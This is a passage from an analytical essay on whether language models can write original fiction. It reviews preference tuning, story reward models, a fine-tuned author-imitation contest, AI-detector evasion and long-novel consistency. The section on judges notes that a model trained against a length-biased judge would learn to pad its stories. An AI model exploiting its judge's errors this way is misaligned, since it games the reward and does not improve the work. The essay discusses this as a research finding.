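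Elkins treats tuning as a hypothesis. Her early experiments differed from the newer studies in the model, training data, prompts, settings and amount of human intervention, and any of these could explain why the old output seems livelier. Her team also had direct access to the models and trained them to be specialists, while several recent studies used generic requests to a chatbot. In preliminary results from her laboratory, the same model wrote markedly different fiction depending on how people accessed and prompted it. These results support Gwern's warning about lower bounds, but they don't show that tuning caused the difference between the old and new output.

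Elkins says that even her more creative early experiments could not sustain a long story, a limitation that admirers of the old models' style can easily forget. A base model may write a surprising paragraph and then drift off topic, and a person who publishes only the best samples hides how often that happens.

Gwern also goes further than the lower-bound argument allows by inferring that, if a heavily tuned model's prose is merely dull, the underlying model must be "much better". It might be, but a lower bound can't show how much better. Tuned models have also improved. Gwern's *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) reported that they had reached the point where "you can curate good stuff out of them", and Lawrence's voters preferred a tuned ChatGPT's stories to those of four successful novelists.

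OpenAI's story complicates both sides' arguments. The model that wrote it was meant for fiction, so corporate caution can't fully explain the story's mannerisms. But if Nostalgebraist is right about how the style arose, OpenAI replaced one kind of preference tuning with another and got a different house style.

There is good evidence that tuning reduces variety, but much weaker evidence that base models are already capable of great writing. Gwern wondered whether a freely available base model, perhaps with a better way of choosing among its outputs, might suddenly do to high-end writing what Stable Diffusion did to illustration. That would require a way to tell which outputs are worth keeping.

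### Proofs have a checker and stories don't

In mathematics, a computer can do that job. People and models can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The computer can accept or reject a proof of any length without relying on anyone's taste.

Developers can therefore train a model by rewarding only the proofs that pass the checker. They do the same with programs that pass their tests, though tests are less reliable. The checker can verify that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is interesting. Even so, it automates far more of the evaluation than anyone can for a story.

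The usual substitute is a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two texts people would prefer. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built one for fiction in *LitBench*, using stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. They paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better.

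Raw vote counts are misleading, so the researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with nearly equal totals. They kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later, since earlier stories have more time to collect votes. Longer stories still won 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed more pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

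The most successful type of judge gives each story a score and converts the difference into a probability, using the same curve that Frey and Osborne used for occupations:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If story A scores 1 point higher than the other story, the judge gives it a 73 percent chance of winning. A 2-point lead raises that to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that the judge gives the real winners a higher chance. The best trained judges picked the more popular story 78 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training, was right 73 percent of the time. When a trained judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its accuracy fell to 72 percent, although written reasoning usually helps in mathematics.

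A score of 78 percent is better than it may look, because Reddit's voters disagree with one another, so no judge could predict their votes perfectly. It is less clear what the judge has learned. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke. A model trained to score well with this judge might become good at writing twists, but that would not have helped it much with the critics who read the New Yorker stories.

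A judge's errors also do more damage in training than in a test, because a model that writes thousands of stories and learns from the highest-scoring ones will learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. When Fein and colleagues skipped the length filter, their judge came to strongly prefer the longer story in most pairs. Any model trained against it would have learned to pad its stories. A proof checker can't reward padding in this way, because making an invalid proof longer doesn't make it valid.

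#### Judges that prefer machine stories

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could pick the preferred story out of four. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, succeeded 66.3 percent of the time, and StoryReward, a judge they trained, reached 75 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with LitBench's, because guessing is right half the time with two stories and a quarter of the time with four.

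| Judge | Test | Correct by guessing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LitBench | 50% | 73% |
| Best judges trained on LitBench | LitBench | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | StoryAlign | 25% | 66.3% |
| StoryReward | StoryAlign | 25% | 75.0% |

Several general-purpose reward models did worse than guessing, and one was right only 14.9 percent of the time. GPT-4o did best when the stories differed mainly in fluency, where it was right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent when they differed mainly in creativity. Existing judges also did significantly worse when the preferred story was by a human and the other three were by machines. Training a model with such a judge would push it towards the prose that models already write.

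However, the test can't reveal a bias towards human stories. In the part that included them, the human story was always the right answer, so a judge that always chose it would have scored 100 percent. Xia and colleagues also built much of StoryReward's training data on the assumption that human stories are generally better, which they checked on 20 examples. That assumption matches critics' preferences, but not those of the general readers who mostly enjoyed the machine's flash fiction more.

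Sun thinks evaluation may be the easiest of her three problems to solve. Current practice could be much better. A writing evaluator for the data company Scale AI told her that the job included counting exclamation marks to measure tone and grading fan fiction for "factuality". She proposes hiring people with better taste, and cites the 14 questions in *Art or Artifice?* as a sign that experts can put their taste into words.

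Better evaluators would surely help, but that study is less encouraging than Sun suggests. Its experts often disagreed about individual questions, and when language models answered the same questions, no model's answers correlated positively with the experts'. Developers would still have to decide whose taste to train for, and a company with a general audience has little reason to choose the critics'.

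### Attempts to restore variety

The easiest way to get more varied writing from a chatbot is to change the prompt. Verbalized Sampling prompts the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. A program then picks from the list. The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, so asking for several makes it include less typical ones.

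Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of them after the plain request and 87.2 percent when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 93.8 percent compared with 92.4 percent after the plain request. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers together. Listing facts is much easier than inventing plots, so these results are weak evidence of how varied the stories would be.

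Users with direct access to a model can raise its temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often. This partly counteracts the sharpening, but it works on only one word or piece of a word at a time. Elkins points out that more surprising words don't create a successful plot surprise, which has to make sense afterwards. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, too little variety makes text repetitive, while too much makes it random and unhelpful.

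Selecting the best of many stories looks more promising. Xia and colleagues had a Llama model write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and human annotators ranked them. Different judges then chose one story from each set. StoryReward's choice was worse than another judge's in fewer than 30 percent of comparisons. Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with 64 stories per prompt, and the 46 people they recruited consistently preferred the story their judge rated best to the one it rated worst. That comparison is easy, since the best and worst of 64 stories should differ greatly in quality. Selection also can't supply a plot that none of the stories contains.

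Gwern combines selection with prompting by having a model brainstorm ideas, rank them and develop the best. Gwern also has the model suggest edits to a good piece of writing. These edits usually make the writing sound more like ChatGPT, so Gwern gives them back to the model as examples of what to avoid. Gwern found that the suggestions improved, particularly when the model first had to explain why the earlier ones were bad. Both methods depend on a person who can recognize good writing, and Gwern has not tested them on readers who don't know how the text was produced.

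Other researchers are changing how models are trained. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes annotations as a remedy, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proposes further fine-tuning. Zierstek (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, describes training a model to turn a prompt into a series of summaries and then into the text of a real book. The final target is always human-written prose, so the model doesn't have to learn from raters' preferences at that stage. Its output moved from the assistant style towards human literary writing.

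## Models trained on one author's books against trained writers

Fine-tuning a model on one author's books can remove much of the chatbot style that expert readers dislike. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report the full results of the contest that Chakrabarty and Dhillon also analysed, in which models and trained writers imitated acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The experts clearly preferred the writers' passages to those of prompted models, but slightly preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the writers'. General readers preferred the fine-tuned models' passages by a wider margin. This is good evidence that models can write better than the dull prose typical of chatbots. It is much weaker evidence of originality, because the style and content of every passage came from an existing book.

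### How the contest worked

Two AI researchers and a copyright scholar ran the study. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis once the results are in. They and five doctoral students of English literature chose 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, they took a real passage and prepared a detailed description of what happens in it.

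The 28 writers worked from this description, 20 sample passages and notes on the author's style. They chose which authors to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 a passage. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same instructions and samples, and each wrote one passage per author.

For the fine-tuning test, the researchers picked 30 of the authors, all living, and bought their e-books. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to reproduce the original passages from their descriptions. A 65,000-word novel supplies roughly 145 training examples. The researchers left the passage they would use in the contest out of the training data, then gave the trained model its description. Each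 of the 30 models wrote one passage, which competed against all three human passages for that author.

Three of the writers judged each pair as experts, and about 20 of 516 college graduates judged it as general readers. No writer judged their own work. When judging style, readers also saw the author's original passage.

### Turning odds ratios into percentages

| Readers | Machine text | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: chose machine | Style: odds ratio | Style: chose machine |
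|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

Experts chose the machine's writing 58 percent of the time. The odds ratio of 1.87 is easy to misread as 1.87 choices for the machine to every one for a person, which would be 65 percent.

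The difference comes from how the researchers set up their data. Each judgement fills two rows, one for each passage, and the odds ratio compares the machine's rows with the human rows. If readers choose the machine with probability *p*, its passage has odds of winning of *p* / (1 − *p*), and the human passage has odds of (1 − *p*) / *p*. Dividing one by the other gives:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

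For the experts, *p* was 0.578. Dividing 0.578 by 0.422 gives odds of 1.37, and squaring that gives the reported 1.87, apart from rounding. The ordinary odds are therefore the square root of the reported figure. For general readers, the square root of 5.42 is 2.33, so they chose the fine-tuned model 2.33 times as often as they chose a person, or 70 percent of the time.

The same squaring inflates the results for prompting. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that experts had a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing. But when judging quality, experts chose the human passage 73 percent of the time, or 2.7 times as often as the machine's.

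### How firm is the experts' preference?

Fine-tuning changed the experts' choices far more than the public's. GPT-4o won 19 percent of the experts' quality judgements when prompted and 58 percent after fine-tuning, while its share among general readers rose only from 62 to 70 percent. The two tests aren't exactly comparable, because only the prompted one covered all 50 authors, but the large rise among experts supports Gwern's warning about lower bounds.

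In a scene by the writer Tony Tulathimutte, a character named Kant comes out by email to everyone he knows and gets a mild response. When prompted to write the scene, GPT-4o compared the following weeks to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three experts preferred the human version and complained about overwrought comparisons. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o described the replies as "a turbocharged Like button". All three experts preferred this passage to the same human one, and two praised its narrative voice. A general reader quoted by Chakrabarty and Dhillon found the machine's passage hard to follow and liked the simple language of the human one.

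After fine-tuning, the machine's overall lead on quality among experts, at 58 percent, is less secure than it looks. Experts who judged the same pair agreed strongly, with a score of 0.67 where 1 would be perfect, so three votes on one pair provide less information than three votes on different pairs. A standard correction divides the 270 votes by 1 + 2 × 0.67, which leaves the equivalent of about 115 independent votes. The margin of error around 58 percent is then about nine points either way, so experts might be evenly split. The machine's lead on style is large enough to remain clear after this correction.

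The researchers had planned an analysis that allowed for differences between writing prompts as well as between readers. It ran into technical problems, so they allowed only for differences between readers. They say their conclusions didn't change. Still, the fine-tuning results depend on 30 machine passages, one from each model.

Fine-tuned models sometimes make grammatical mistakes, so the researchers also had GPT-4o correct errors and "any other awkward construction" in the models' passages before anyone judged them. The human passage about Kant went to the judges with "fantasizing" misspelled. One typo probably didn't decide many votes, but correcting awkward sentences could easily matter when judges are comparing the quality of prose.

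When prompted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the overall figures suggest. Experts chose its passages for quality 43 percent of the time, and the margin of error includes an even split. They chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's passages 19 percent of the time each. A poor result from one prompted chatbot therefore doesn't reliably predict how others will do, even those of the same generation.

General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. After fine-tuning, they chose the machine's writing 70 percent of the time, but their agreement was only 0.12. This suggests a broad, mild preference for the machine's writing that depended little on which pair they were judging, rather than a shared view about which passages were good.

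### Some authors were harder to imitate

The models' writing won more than half of the style judgements for 29 of the 30 authors, and more than half of the quality judgements for 28. Each author's figures combine nine expert judgements with 63 from general readers, so they mostly reflect general readers' preferences.

Readers thought the machine was closer to the author's style most often for Roxane Gay, in 71 of 72 judgements, and least often for Tulathimutte, in only 13. They still preferred the machine's Tulathimutte passage for quality slightly more than half the time. The model imitating Cheryl Strayed did best on quality, chosen 93 percent of the time, while those imitating Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee lost narrowly, with 49 percent each.

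Tulathimutte had published only two books, so his model had the least training text. That probably doesn't explain its result, because the amount of text made almost no difference across the 30 authors. A model can therefore produce a convincing imitation of a writer who hasn't had a long career.

### AI detectors and clichés

Nearly all the fine-tuned passages also evaded software meant to detect machine writing. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only one of the 30 fine-tuned ones (3 percent). Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91 percent of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither flagged any human passage at the strict threshold the researchers used. A publisher who relied on these detectors would miss nearly all passages like the fine-tuned ones.

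Chakrabarty and colleagues think experts changed their minds because fine-tuning removed machine habits such as clichés. When models were prompted, experts were much less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as machine-like. The share of a passage's words that were part of clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of this link between Pangram's ratings and experts' choices. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

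The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Clichés explained less than a fifth of the original link. After fine-tuning, nearly every passage had a low detector score, so there was little variation to analyse. The experts' comments suggest that they also responded to qualities the model had gained, such as the humour and online slang in the Kant passage, which removing clichés would not produce.

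### The cost of an imitation

Training a model on one author's books and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276. The median was $81, of which about $78 was for training and $3 for generating the text. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the writers in their study would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, so the median cost of using a model was 99.7 percent lower.

However, the $81 buys raw text, not a novel. As the researchers acknowledge, it excludes the price of the author's books and the work of planning, selecting and editing. They never asked a model for a passage longer than a few hundred words. The low price is more relevant to short commissions, where a client might use a single passage, and to repeat use, because the model needs training only once.

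Chakrabarty and colleagues connect these results to copyright law. In a lawsuit by authors against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that a flood of machine-written books could harm the market for human ones, but he doubted that it would take many sales from famous authors, whose readers look for their books in particular. The researchers reply that readers liked imitations of the distinctive voices that should have protected such authors.

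The study's results don't refute the judge, because the readers didn't see the authors' names. Someone who wants the new Sally Rooney novel may not accept an equally good imitation. The results are more worrying for unknown writers, whose prose has to attract readers without the help of a familiar name.

### Why the companion paper gives different figures

In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's 2026 paper, the experts preferred human writing 82.7 percent of the time when the models were prompted, and machine writing 62.2 percent of the time after the models were fine-tuned. The corresponding figures in the 2025 paper work out to 73 and 58 percent.

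The 2025 paper counts every judgement separately. The companion paper counts each pair once, by the majority vote of the three experts, so a two-to-one vote has the same weight as a unanimous one.

Majority voting usually makes a lead look bigger. If each of three judges independently prefers one side with probability *q*, the chance that at least two of them do is:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

The result is 82 percent when *q* is 0.727 and 62 percent when *q* is 0.578, both very close to the published figures. The match is partly luck, because judges of the same pair are not independent. For style with prompting, majority voting barely changed the result. The human passages won 72 percent of majority votes and 71 percent of single votes.

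The papers' findings also differ on whether fine-tuning closes the gap between experts and the public. The companion paper used 131 general readers and found no significant difference after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues found a significant difference with 516 readers, and their larger sample makes this result the better guide. On quality, the gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12.

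### What the writers said afterwards

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. Each writer received a list of 15 pairs of passages beforehand. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred a machine's passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred a machine's passage to another person's.

Many of the writers were distressed. One felt "a little humbled, but mostly upset". Another had been confident about an imitation of Roxane Gay, an admired author, and now doubted their own command of language. A third went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" Several no longer trusted their ability to recognise AI writing.

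Some questioned how they had judged. One worried that they had looked mainly for "readability" and chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one, a habit critics usually attribute to general readers. Others decided that the value of writing lay in the process. For one, writing was a way of seeing and thinking, and having a machine produce the text would remove that benefit, however good the text was.

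A few writers blamed their own training. One compared the uniform voice of AI with the "homogenizing impulse of American MFA programs" (master's degrees in creative writing). If that is right, the human competitors may have been easier to beat than writers with less conventional styles.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon call the reaction an identity crisis. The interviews probably made it look more severe, because the list included only pairs that the machine had won, and some of the prepared questions were directly about damage to the writers' confidence. The writers might have been calmer if the list had also included their wins over the prompted chatbots. But they had explained their choices before they knew the source, so they couldn't easily dismiss their praise for the machine's writing as politeness or hype.

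### Does imitation count as original writing?

One objection is that nobody in the contest had to invent much. The style was someone else's, and the description supplied the characters, the events and their order, and sometimes even the wording. For example, the human, prompted and fine-tuned versions of the Kant passage all call the period after his email the "Year of Damp Feet", so the phrase presumably came from the description.

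Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that the task still required original composition. A writer who knows what happens in a scene must still choose the words, syntax, voice and the way a narrator presents events, and literary fiction depends heavily on those choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon add that writers have always learned by imitation. The novelist George Saunders says students arrive on his writing course imitating other writers, and the author Benjamin Nugent spent much of his twenties trying to imitate Saunders.

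The reply is right about the prose. The three versions of the Kant passage differ enormously, and the fine-tuned models did not simply copy sentences. The largest share of a passage made up of phrases that also appear in the author's books was 10.2 percent, for Ishiguro, and the researchers found no such phrases for five of the authors. This measure can't detect an image or idea borrowed in new words, but it rules out passages assembled from quotations.

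The reply doesn't cover the larger kinds of originality. In Boden's terms, the models explored a style that an author had already created. A model can imitate Han Kang only because she wrote her books first. Neither side in the contest had a chance to plan a story, choose a subject or develop a new voice, so the results can't show which side would do these better.

It also put the human writers at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning had trained the models on this exact exercise, using an author's whole output, while most writers aim to sound like themselves. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that their writers may not be especially good mimics. The researchers withheld the test passage from the training data, but not the rest of the book it came from. The model trained to imitate Tulathimutte, for example, had seen other parts of *Rejection*, the book that contains the Kant passage, whereas the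 writers' instructions included 20 short extracts from across his work. A fairer test of creative ability would let the writers submit their own stories and have a fine-tuned model invent one too.

The published contest didn't test whether judges preferred the machine's passages to the famous authors' own writing, because all the human passages were imitations too. The researchers left out the originals because judges might have recognised them or found them online. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* nevertheless summarises the research as finding that students preferred some imitations "to the writers themselves", or couldn't tell them apart.

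### Later evidence

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite The New York Times quiz from March 2026 as independent support. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54 percent preferred the machine's passages. The quiz fits the finding that the public mildly prefers machine prose, but it didn't use models fine-tuned on each author, so it doesn't test the experts' change of mind. The researchers also cite an essay by Vauhini Vara in The New Yorker, in which accomplished novelists had trouble recognising fine-tuned imitations. This evidence is closer to the original question, although recognising a machine's work is a different task from judging its quality.

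The longest passages in the imitation contest were about 450 words, which may be too short to reveal uneven quality. In the 2026 paper *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations*, keen readers of fiction compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. The machine translations varied in quality much more within a single book than the human ones did. Translation is a different task, but if fine-tuned fiction is similarly uneven, someone reading such a short passage could easily see only a good stretch.

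## Why a whole novel is harder to generate than a picture or a page

A 90,000-word novel is 200 times as long as the longest passages in the imitation contest. Language models can now produce that many words for little more than a dollar, and with the right software they can keep track of what each character knows from one chapter to the next. Readers of these novels still complain about repetition, weak dialogue and books that start better than they end. These complaints are the best support for the claim that original literary writing is harder for machines than pictures are. But much of the difficulty comes from length, and pictures also get harder to generate when many of them have to fit together.

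### The AI-Fiction Paradox

Language models have trained on thousands of novels, yet they struggle to write a compelling one. Elkins calls this the "AI-Fiction Paradox", since training data usually has a strong effect on what a model can write. Companies wanted books badly enough to take legal risks for them. Meta trained models on Books3, a collection with roughly 60,000 works of fiction, and on material from the pirate library LibGen, even though people inside the company called using LibGen a "medium-high legal risk".

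The paradox is weaker than it sounds. Elkins concedes that the court records show that developers valued books, but not that they valued fiction specifically. Most of the decisions behind a novel also don't appear in the finished text. *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay by an engineering student in China, gives the example of a writer who decides in chapter five to let a private conflict widen into a social one. A model trained on the novel gets the chapter but not the drafts in which the writer tried something else.

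Missing drafts can't be the whole explanation, though, because image models also learn from finished pictures without seeing the sketches. They have an advantage because most of them can rework the whole picture while generating it.

Zierstek tried to reconstruct the missing plans for about 6,000 public-domain books with scene and chapter summaries, which it used in training. The resulting model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality, but Zierstek lists consistency over a long text as a remaining challenge. The summaries also record only what happens in each book, not what its author considered and rejected.

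### Surprising at first, inevitable afterwards

Elkins's main example is *Pride and Prejudice*. Elizabeth Bennet finds Darcy arrogant, and he dismisses her as "tolerable; but not handsome enough to tempt me". Then a letter from him shows her that she has misjudged both him and the charming Wickham. Looking back, readers can see that Austen prepared for this, because Wickham was evasive all along and Darcy was consistent. Elkins calls this "narrative causation", meaning that an event should surprise readers when it happens and seem almost inevitable afterwards. Even in a romance novel, where everyone knows that the couple will end up together, readers shouldn't be able to predict how.

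She argues that this is hard for a program that writes one word after another, because nobody can fully judge a twist until the plot is complete. But models can plan ahead to some extent. Elkins cites *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside a model while it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting a line, the model identified rhyming words that could end it, then wrote the line to reach one of them. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or replaced it with another, the model wrote a different line to fit.

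This shows that a program trained to predict the next word can do some planning, contrary to a common argument. But the plan covered only a line or two of verse, as Elkins points out, which is much shorter than a chapter.

A model can write an outline first instead of holding a whole plot internally. Google DeepMind's writing app, Fabula, requires this. The model has to plan surprises that make the audience rethink what they know, then check that each one makes sense in retrospect, which is close to Elkins's definition. More elaborate versions generate several plans, have an AI critic list the strengths and weaknesses of each, and keep the best. In their own evaluations, Mirowski and colleagues found that this search produced significantly better stories but made the app much slower. Even with a plan that puts Darcy's letter in the right chapter, the model still has to write earlier chapters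 that make Elizabeth's mistake believable.

### Details that change their meaning

In a murder mystery, the killer may first appear as a casual guest at a dinner party. Once readers know who did it, the small talk in that scene becomes evidence. Elkins thinks models handle this badly partly because most of their training text, such as manuals and news reports, tends to repeat what matters and put it where readers will notice it, whereas a novelist may hide it. A novelist who decides in chapter twenty that the gardener did it can also go back to chapter three and add a muddy boot by the door, but a model that writes the book in one pass can't revise earlier chapters.

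Her evidence is mostly about reading. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), by Marzena Karpinska and colleagues, introduced NoCha, a test based on 67 recent novels. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. In an example on NoCha's website, from the novel *The Tainted Cup*, the two claims differ on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. She can't, because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning.

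A model gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-4o scored highest of the ten models, at 55.8 percent, on a task that human readers found easy. Elkins instead emphasises that the models averaged 59.8 percent when a single sentence could settle a claim and 41.6 percent when it took the whole book.

The scoring makes the models look worse than they were. If a model's answers to the two claims were independent, a score of 41.6 percent would mean that it judged about 64 percent of single claims correctly (0.645 × 0.645 = 0.416), and a score of 59.8 percent would mean about 77 percent. The gap remains, but these models are more than two years old.

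Newer results are mixed. Elkins cites a 2026 benchmark by Sil Hamilton and colleagues in which none of seven leading models stayed reliable on questions about plot, setting and the passage of time beyond 64,000 tokens, or roughly 48,000 words. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had an AI judge list the contradictions in machine-written stories. The judge reported about 40 percent fewer contradictions per 10,000 words in 50,000-word stories than in 20,000-word ones, and the rate fell by about as much again at 100,000 words. Wan and Chen attribute these declines to the judge missing more contradictions.

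The judge did better when Wan and Chen asked it to check only the last 10,000 words or so against everything before them. It then found explicit contradictions just as reliably in very long stories as in shorter ones. A recent model can therefore detect that two distant facts clash if it is told where to look. Neither test measured whether it could detect that a dinner guest's small talk had become important, which is still easier than writing the scene.

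### Emotion from the word to the whole book

Elkins considers emotion perhaps the hardest part. She and Chun have charted hundreds of novels with programs that score how positive or negative each word or passage is and smooth the scores into a curve. Even the curve for *To the Lighthouse*, which has very little plot, has clear peaks and valleys. Elkins argues that a novelist has to shape feeling in the word, the sentence, the scene and the whole book at once. Elizabeth's acceptance of Darcy would seem abrupt if Austen didn't soften her view of him gradually, in the wording as well as the events.

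Machine-written stories seem emotionally flat. A 2024 study by Yufei Tian and colleagues, cited by Elkins, found them "homogeneously positive" and less tense than human ones. Building features such as turning points into the generation process improved performance by more than 40 percent, so part of the problem was that nobody had specified them.

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with timing. When a model continued a stand-up routine, it tended to put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas human comedians alternated punchlines with setups. The researchers trained a small model on human material to predict how funny or suspenseful the next segment should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. A larger model then wrote six versions of the segment, and a third model picked the one closest to the target. This method brought the rise and fall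 of humour and suspense 12 to 35 percent closer to the human pattern. Just showing the larger model an example hardly helped.

An AI model did the measuring, although its scores broadly matched the ratings of ten people. The routines and stories also averaged only six or seven segments, so the method may help with a scene but not a whole book. Elkins derives her own theory from the curves of existing novels, which doesn't show that a machine could move readers by reproducing those curves.

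### Keeping a long story consistent

Every new passage in a story has to agree with everything before it, so the work of staying consistent grows faster than the story. A story with three chapters has three pairs of chapters that could contradict each other, and a novel with thirty has 435.

When Stephen Marche made the novella *Death of an Author* in 2023, ChatGPT could write only about 600 words at a time, so he had to assemble the book from fragments. *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, a review in Wired, criticizes the book because its staid academic hero calls his estranged spouse "wifey" and seems not to know a central fact about the murdered author whose work he has studied for years.

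Wan and Chen's program, NSTAgent, writes an outline and then one chapter at a time. After each chapter, the model updates three lists: each character's situation, including what they want, know and own; past events that may matter later; and what the story still needs to resolve, such as an unexplained clue. It can also search earlier chapters and correct factual mistakes in them. Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler method in which the model rewrites a running summary after each chapter. The table shows how many contradictions the AI judge found per 10,000 words at the end of stories of different lengths.

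| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, running summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, three lists | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three lists | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

With the lists, a story of 100,000 words was barely less consistent than one of 10,000. The longer story cost $1.32 to write with DeepSeek's model. At seven contradictions per 10,000 words, the whole book would still contain about 70, if the rest resembled the part the judge checked. Wan and Chen compared only machine methods, so it isn't clear how many the same judge would find in a published novel.

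The design also limits what the program can write. The outline never changes once the first chapter is under way, and the model may revise earlier chapters only to fix mistakes. Although it can keep track of the clues it has planted, it can't rework the beginning to fit a better idea that emerges halfway through.

### The cost of choosing

Making many versions and keeping the best one works well for pictures, because someone can look over twelve in about a minute. A 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute, so reading twelve versions takes 72 hours.

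| What someone has to judge | Time for twelve | Cost at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1 minute | $0.17 |
| 500-word stories | 24 minutes | $4 |
| 2,400-word stories | 1 hour 55 minutes | $19 |
| 50,000-word novels | 40 hours | $400 |
| 90,000-word novels | 72 hours | $720 |

Generating twelve long stories at Wan and Chen's price would cost about $16, so nearly all of the expense is in reading them. A reader can save time by giving up on bad drafts early, as literary agents do, but the opening chapters of machine-written fiction are a poor guide to the rest. Such fiction tends to start well and end badly, according to Wang, Gao and colleagues in *Towards A “Novel” Benchmark*.

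Choosing chapter by chapter takes less time. For a novel of thirty 3,000-word chapters, reading four versions of each chapter takes 24 hours. But the liveliest version of chapter four may give away something that should stay hidden until chapter twenty.

Reading time also slows preference tuning, because comparing two novels takes 12 hours. In that time, someone who looks at twelve pictures a minute could compare 4,320 pairs. Developers therefore have a strong reason to collect preferences about short samples, but a model can't learn much about endings from them.

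An AI judge could read all twelve novels quickly, but its judgments of quality are unreliable. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers and an AI judge scored the same 15 complete long stories on a 100-point scale. The AI's scores averaged 5.7 points higher, and their correlation with the human scores was 0.55 overall and only 0.38 for style and creativity.

Training an AI judge on real readers' opinions may help. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) assembled 340,000 reader reviews of 600 recently published books for this kind of work. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that a small model trained on reader reviews matched human judgements better than GPT-4o did, but it calls the overall evidence on AI judges mixed.

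### What readers of complete machine-written books found

The most ambitious test used the University of Maryland's *Autofiction* software to generate 41 books in various genres, which are posted on a website. The software divides the work among AI agents that outline the book, draft the chapters in parallel, review each chapter, check the whole manuscript for repetition and contradictions, and revise it. A typical novel has 18 chapters and takes about 200 agent jobs, which would cost $120 to $250 at standard prices. The researchers used mainly GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People wrote the premises and adjusted the prompts, but nobody edited the novels' text.

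Readers reviewed the books and commented on individual chapters and paragraphs, and the site recorded how long they read. *AutoFiction* reports that readers found interesting ideas and descriptions, but that the books often lacked long-range coherence and good prose. Concepts kept recurring, details distracted from the story, and the dialogue was weak.

Readers still noticed repetition and flat dialogue, even though the researchers had designed the reviewing stages to catch both. But many of the books came from earlier versions of the software that lacked some of those stages. The site also labels every book as AI-generated, which may have made readers harsher.

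Wang and colleagues included human fiction as well as machine fiction and collaborations between the two, in English and Chinese. Human judges rated the work on ten measures, from the overall story down to small details. The decline from beginning to end was one of the clearest differences they found between machine and human fiction.

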